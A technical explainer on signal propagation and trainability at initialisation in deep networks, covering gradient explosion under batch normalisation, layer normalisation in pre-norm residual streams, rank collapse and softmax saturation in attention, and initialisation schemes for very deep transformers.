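The squared gradient grows by a factor of 1.467 per layer, or about 200 million over 50 layers. ReLU networks deeper than about 50 layers failed to train at every batch size tested. This depth limit was nearly the same on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and with SGD and RMSProp. It was close to 16 gradient scales, whereas the limit for plain networks was 6 correlation depths, so neither multiple is universal.

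Surprisingly, networks of 10 to 50 layers still trained with such gradients, and measurements over the first few steps suggest why. The lower layers have the largest gradients, so the first step makes their weights much larger. Multiplying the weights before a normalisation by some factor leaves the output unchanged and divides their gradient by that factor, so after one step the gradients are roughly balanced. In deeper networks, the gradients of the lowest layers shrink too much, and their weights then hardly change.

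Because of the same scaling property, the initial variance of weights just before a batch normalisation sets the speed of learning and not the phase. Larger weights have smaller gradients and also need a larger change to have the same effect, so the relative change per step is proportional to 1/σ_w².

Reducing the explosion requires making the activation function more nearly linear over the inputs it receives. Batch normalisation includes a scale γ and a shift β, normally initialised to 1 and 0. Lowering γ in a tanh network keeps its inputs in the straight part of the curve. Setting γ² = 0.31 reduces the stretch factor from 1.18 to about 1.04. In a ReLU network, a positive β moves most inputs to the side where the slope is 1. Another option is to increase ε, a small constant added to prevent division by zero. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* found that with ε near 1, gradients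 no longer exploded and very deep networks trained. All three changes increased the trainable depth about as much as the theory predicted.

### Layer normalisation keeps a boundary

Layer normalisation computes the mean and standard deviation over the neurons of a layer, for one input at a time. In a wide random layer the pre-activations have a mean close to zero, so the operation just rescales every signal to size 1. Because it normalises each input separately, it cannot remove what different inputs have in common.

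In a plain network with layer normalisation before each activation function, the stretch factor is

χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(z)²] / (σ_w² E[φ(z)²] + σ_b²)

With normalisation, only the ratio of the weight and bias variances matters. For tanh, χ₁ is 1 when σ_b² is 0.07 times σ_w², so the boundary between the phases is a straight line through the origin of the phase diagram. For ReLU without biases, χ₁ is 1 at every weight variance, so the network is always on the edge of chaos. The gap between two inputs' correlation and 1 still shrinks with depth as 1/ℓ², as it does without normalisation at the weight variance of He initialisation.

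Layer normalisation is most useful in combination with skip connections. In the arrangement called pre-norm, each branch normalises its input and the stream itself is left alone. A ReLU branch then adds the same amount, s = σ_v²σ_w²/2, to the stream's size p in every block, however large the stream has become. Dividing by √p on the way into the branch also divides the branch's gradient, so the squared gradient is multiplied by 1 + s/p. Since p_next is p + s, this factor equals p_next/p, and in the product over all blocks everything cancels except the two ends:

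growth of the squared gradient = p_L/p_0 = 1 + sL/p_0

This is linear in depth for any weight variance. The variance affects only the slope, by changing the size of a branch relative to the network's input.

Transformers that normalise after each addition, as the original did, lose this advantage. Normalisation returns the stream to size 1 in every block, so each branch makes up a fixed rather than shrinking share of it, and small losses or gains compound. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev) cites work showing that the gradients of such transformers can vanish exponentially.

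Pre-norm doesn't stop inputs from becoming alike. *Transforming Rank* (2026) measures the effective rank of the signals in random ReLU residual networks, which is roughly the number of independent directions they occupy. The effective rank collapsed with depth at every width tested. ReLU outputs have a positive average, which builds up in the residual stream and eventually dominates it. Subtracting the mean of each branch's input slowed the collapse but did not prevent it, because the next ReLU created a new mean. Normalising each branch's output, with the mean subtracted, prevented the collapse.

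### Attention mixes the inputs themselves

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, such as the words of a sentence or patches of an image, each represented by a vector. Its blocks usually contain two branches. One is a small fully connected network, applied to each token separately. The other is attention, which gives each token a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens. To compute the weights, one random matrix turns each token into a query and another turns each token into a key. A token's scores are the inner products of its query with every token's key, divided by the square root of the key dimension. The softmax function converts these scores into positive weights that add up to 1 and are proportional to the exponentials of the scores.

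The correlation c now describes two tokens in the same sequence, and attention affects it directly. If all the attention scores are nearly equal, every token receives nearly the same average, and without a skip connection all tokens become nearly identical after a single layer. This is rank collapse, and *Signal Propagation in Transformers* shows that it hinders training. One reason is that when all the tokens are the same, every weighted average of them is also the same, so changing the query and key weights has no effect on the output and their gradients are zero.

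With a skip connection the collapse is gradual. Let p be the size of the stream, and suppose the branch normalises its input. Averaging over many tokens keeps only the part they share, whose size is c, so uniform attention changes the correlation to

c_next = (pc + σ_A² c) / (p + σ_A² c)

where σ_A² is the product of the weight variances of the two matrices that the averaged vectors pass through. With p = 1 and σ_A² = 1, one layer raises a correlation of 0.2 to 0.33. If the stream has grown to p = 10, the same layer raises it only to 0.22. Strong skip connections therefore delay the collapse, and so do small attention branches.

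Larger scores have the opposite problem, which is that attention concentrates on a few tokens. For normalised tokens, the variance of a token's scores is s² = σ_Q²σ_K²(1 − c), where σ_Q² and σ_K² are the weight variances of the query and key matrices. (The factor 1 − c appears because a component shared by all the scores does not affect the softmax.) These two variances have the same role as σ_w² in a plain network. The exponentials of many random scores are well studied in statistical physics as the Random Energy Model, which has a sharp transition at s = √(2 ln n), where n is the number of tokens. As s rises past this value, the attention weights go from being spread over many tokens to being almost entirely on a handful.

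In the concentrated regime, tokens copy from different tokens and stay distinct, so the signal survives. But the entropy of the attention weights, which measures how widely they are spread, collapses. The softmax then saturates, as tanh does far from zero, and small changes to the scores barely alter the output. For 1,000 tokens, the transition is at s = 3.7. Typical initial values give an s of about 1 or less, where each token spreads its attention over hundreds of others. Standard transformers therefore start in the regime where rank collapse is the risk, and the strength of the skip connections determines how soon it happens. The factor 1 − c worsens this collapse, because tokens that become more alike also have more equal scores.

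### Transition lines and trained transformers

In *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers*, Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues (2024) treated the tokens as n interacting particles moving through the layers. They derived equations for how a symmetric arrangement, in which every pair of tokens has the same correlation, changes. Attention alone always makes the particles collapse, but the fully connected branches can alter this. According to *Homogenized Transformers* (2026), the result is a phase transition in the forward pass and a corresponding one in the size of the gradients, and the best place to initialise is where the two meet. In a plain tanh network, the single condition χ₁ = 1 puts the network at both transitions. A transformer has more variances to set, and can be at one transition without being at the other. Cowsik and colleagues describe the conditions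 they derived as necessary and sufficient for training deep transformers.

Alekseev's *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* tests the gradient side in more detail, extending the theory to recent transformers that replace layer normalisation with tanh(αx) or erf(αx), where α is a trainable number. Unlike layer normalisation, these functions saturate as the residual stream grows. Gradients therefore behave as they do in tanh residual networks. The gradient factor at layer ℓ is 1 plus a term proportional to 1/√ℓ, so gradients grow as the exponential of √L instead of as a power of L. The coefficient is proportional to α when the stream is large, so starting with a smaller α slows this growth.

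The theory was tested on a 128-block vision transformer with random weights, using small photographs from the CIFAR-100 dataset. In the middle and deep blocks, the predicted gradient growth was typically within a factor of 1.25 of the measured growth. This is good agreement for a theory that assumes uniform attention and equally correlated tokens. The theory was least accurate for large attention weights, where the interactions between tokens that it neglects matter more.

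Alekseev then trained such transformers and found that those with erf(αx) were more sensitive to depth and to the initial weight variances than those with layer normalisation, especially at large α. With small α, they trained stably over a wider range of depths, learning rates and warm-up periods (the initial steps, when the learning rate rises from zero). The experiments covered only the early stages of training, so they measured stability but not final accuracy.

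Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Get Stable*, used similar calculations to design an initialisation. They derived formulas for the size of the signal and the gradient through a complete transformer, then chose the weight variances and branch strengths so that both stay at 1. Their scheme, DeepScaleLM, made it possible to train transformers with 1,000 layers.

### How much the weight variance still matters

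Weight variance affects gradient growth much less in a pre-norm residual network than in a plain one. With 100 ReLU blocks whose branches are as large as the network's input, so that s = p_0, the squared gradient grows by a factor of 101. Doubling the weight variance of one matrix in every branch raises this factor to 201. In a plain tanh network of 100 layers, raising the weight variance from 1.76 to 3.0, which is less than double, raises the factor from 1 to 170 million. An error in weight variance that would make the plain network untrainable therefore only about doubles the squared gradient in the pre-norm network, and a modest change of learning rate can compensate for that.

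This robustness requires both skip connections and normalisation. Without normalisation, the signal in a ReLU network with skip connections grows exponentially with depth unless the branches are scaled down. Without skip connections, batch normalisation limits trainable depth to about 50 layers, whatever the weight variance. Alekseev's experiments show that removing layer normalisation to save computation makes careful tuning necessary again.

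The ratios between variances still matter in networks with both skip connections and normalisation. The size of the branches relative to the input determines how much each block contributes, the attention branches must not be much larger than the fully connected ones, and the query and key variances must keep the attention scores from saturating the softmax. In a pre-norm transformer with a few dozen blocks, standard values work well enough that calculating the order-chaos boundary adds little. With hundreds of blocks, it is worth scaling the branch variances by 1/L, where L is the number of blocks, and this matters more than the exact variance of any single matrix.
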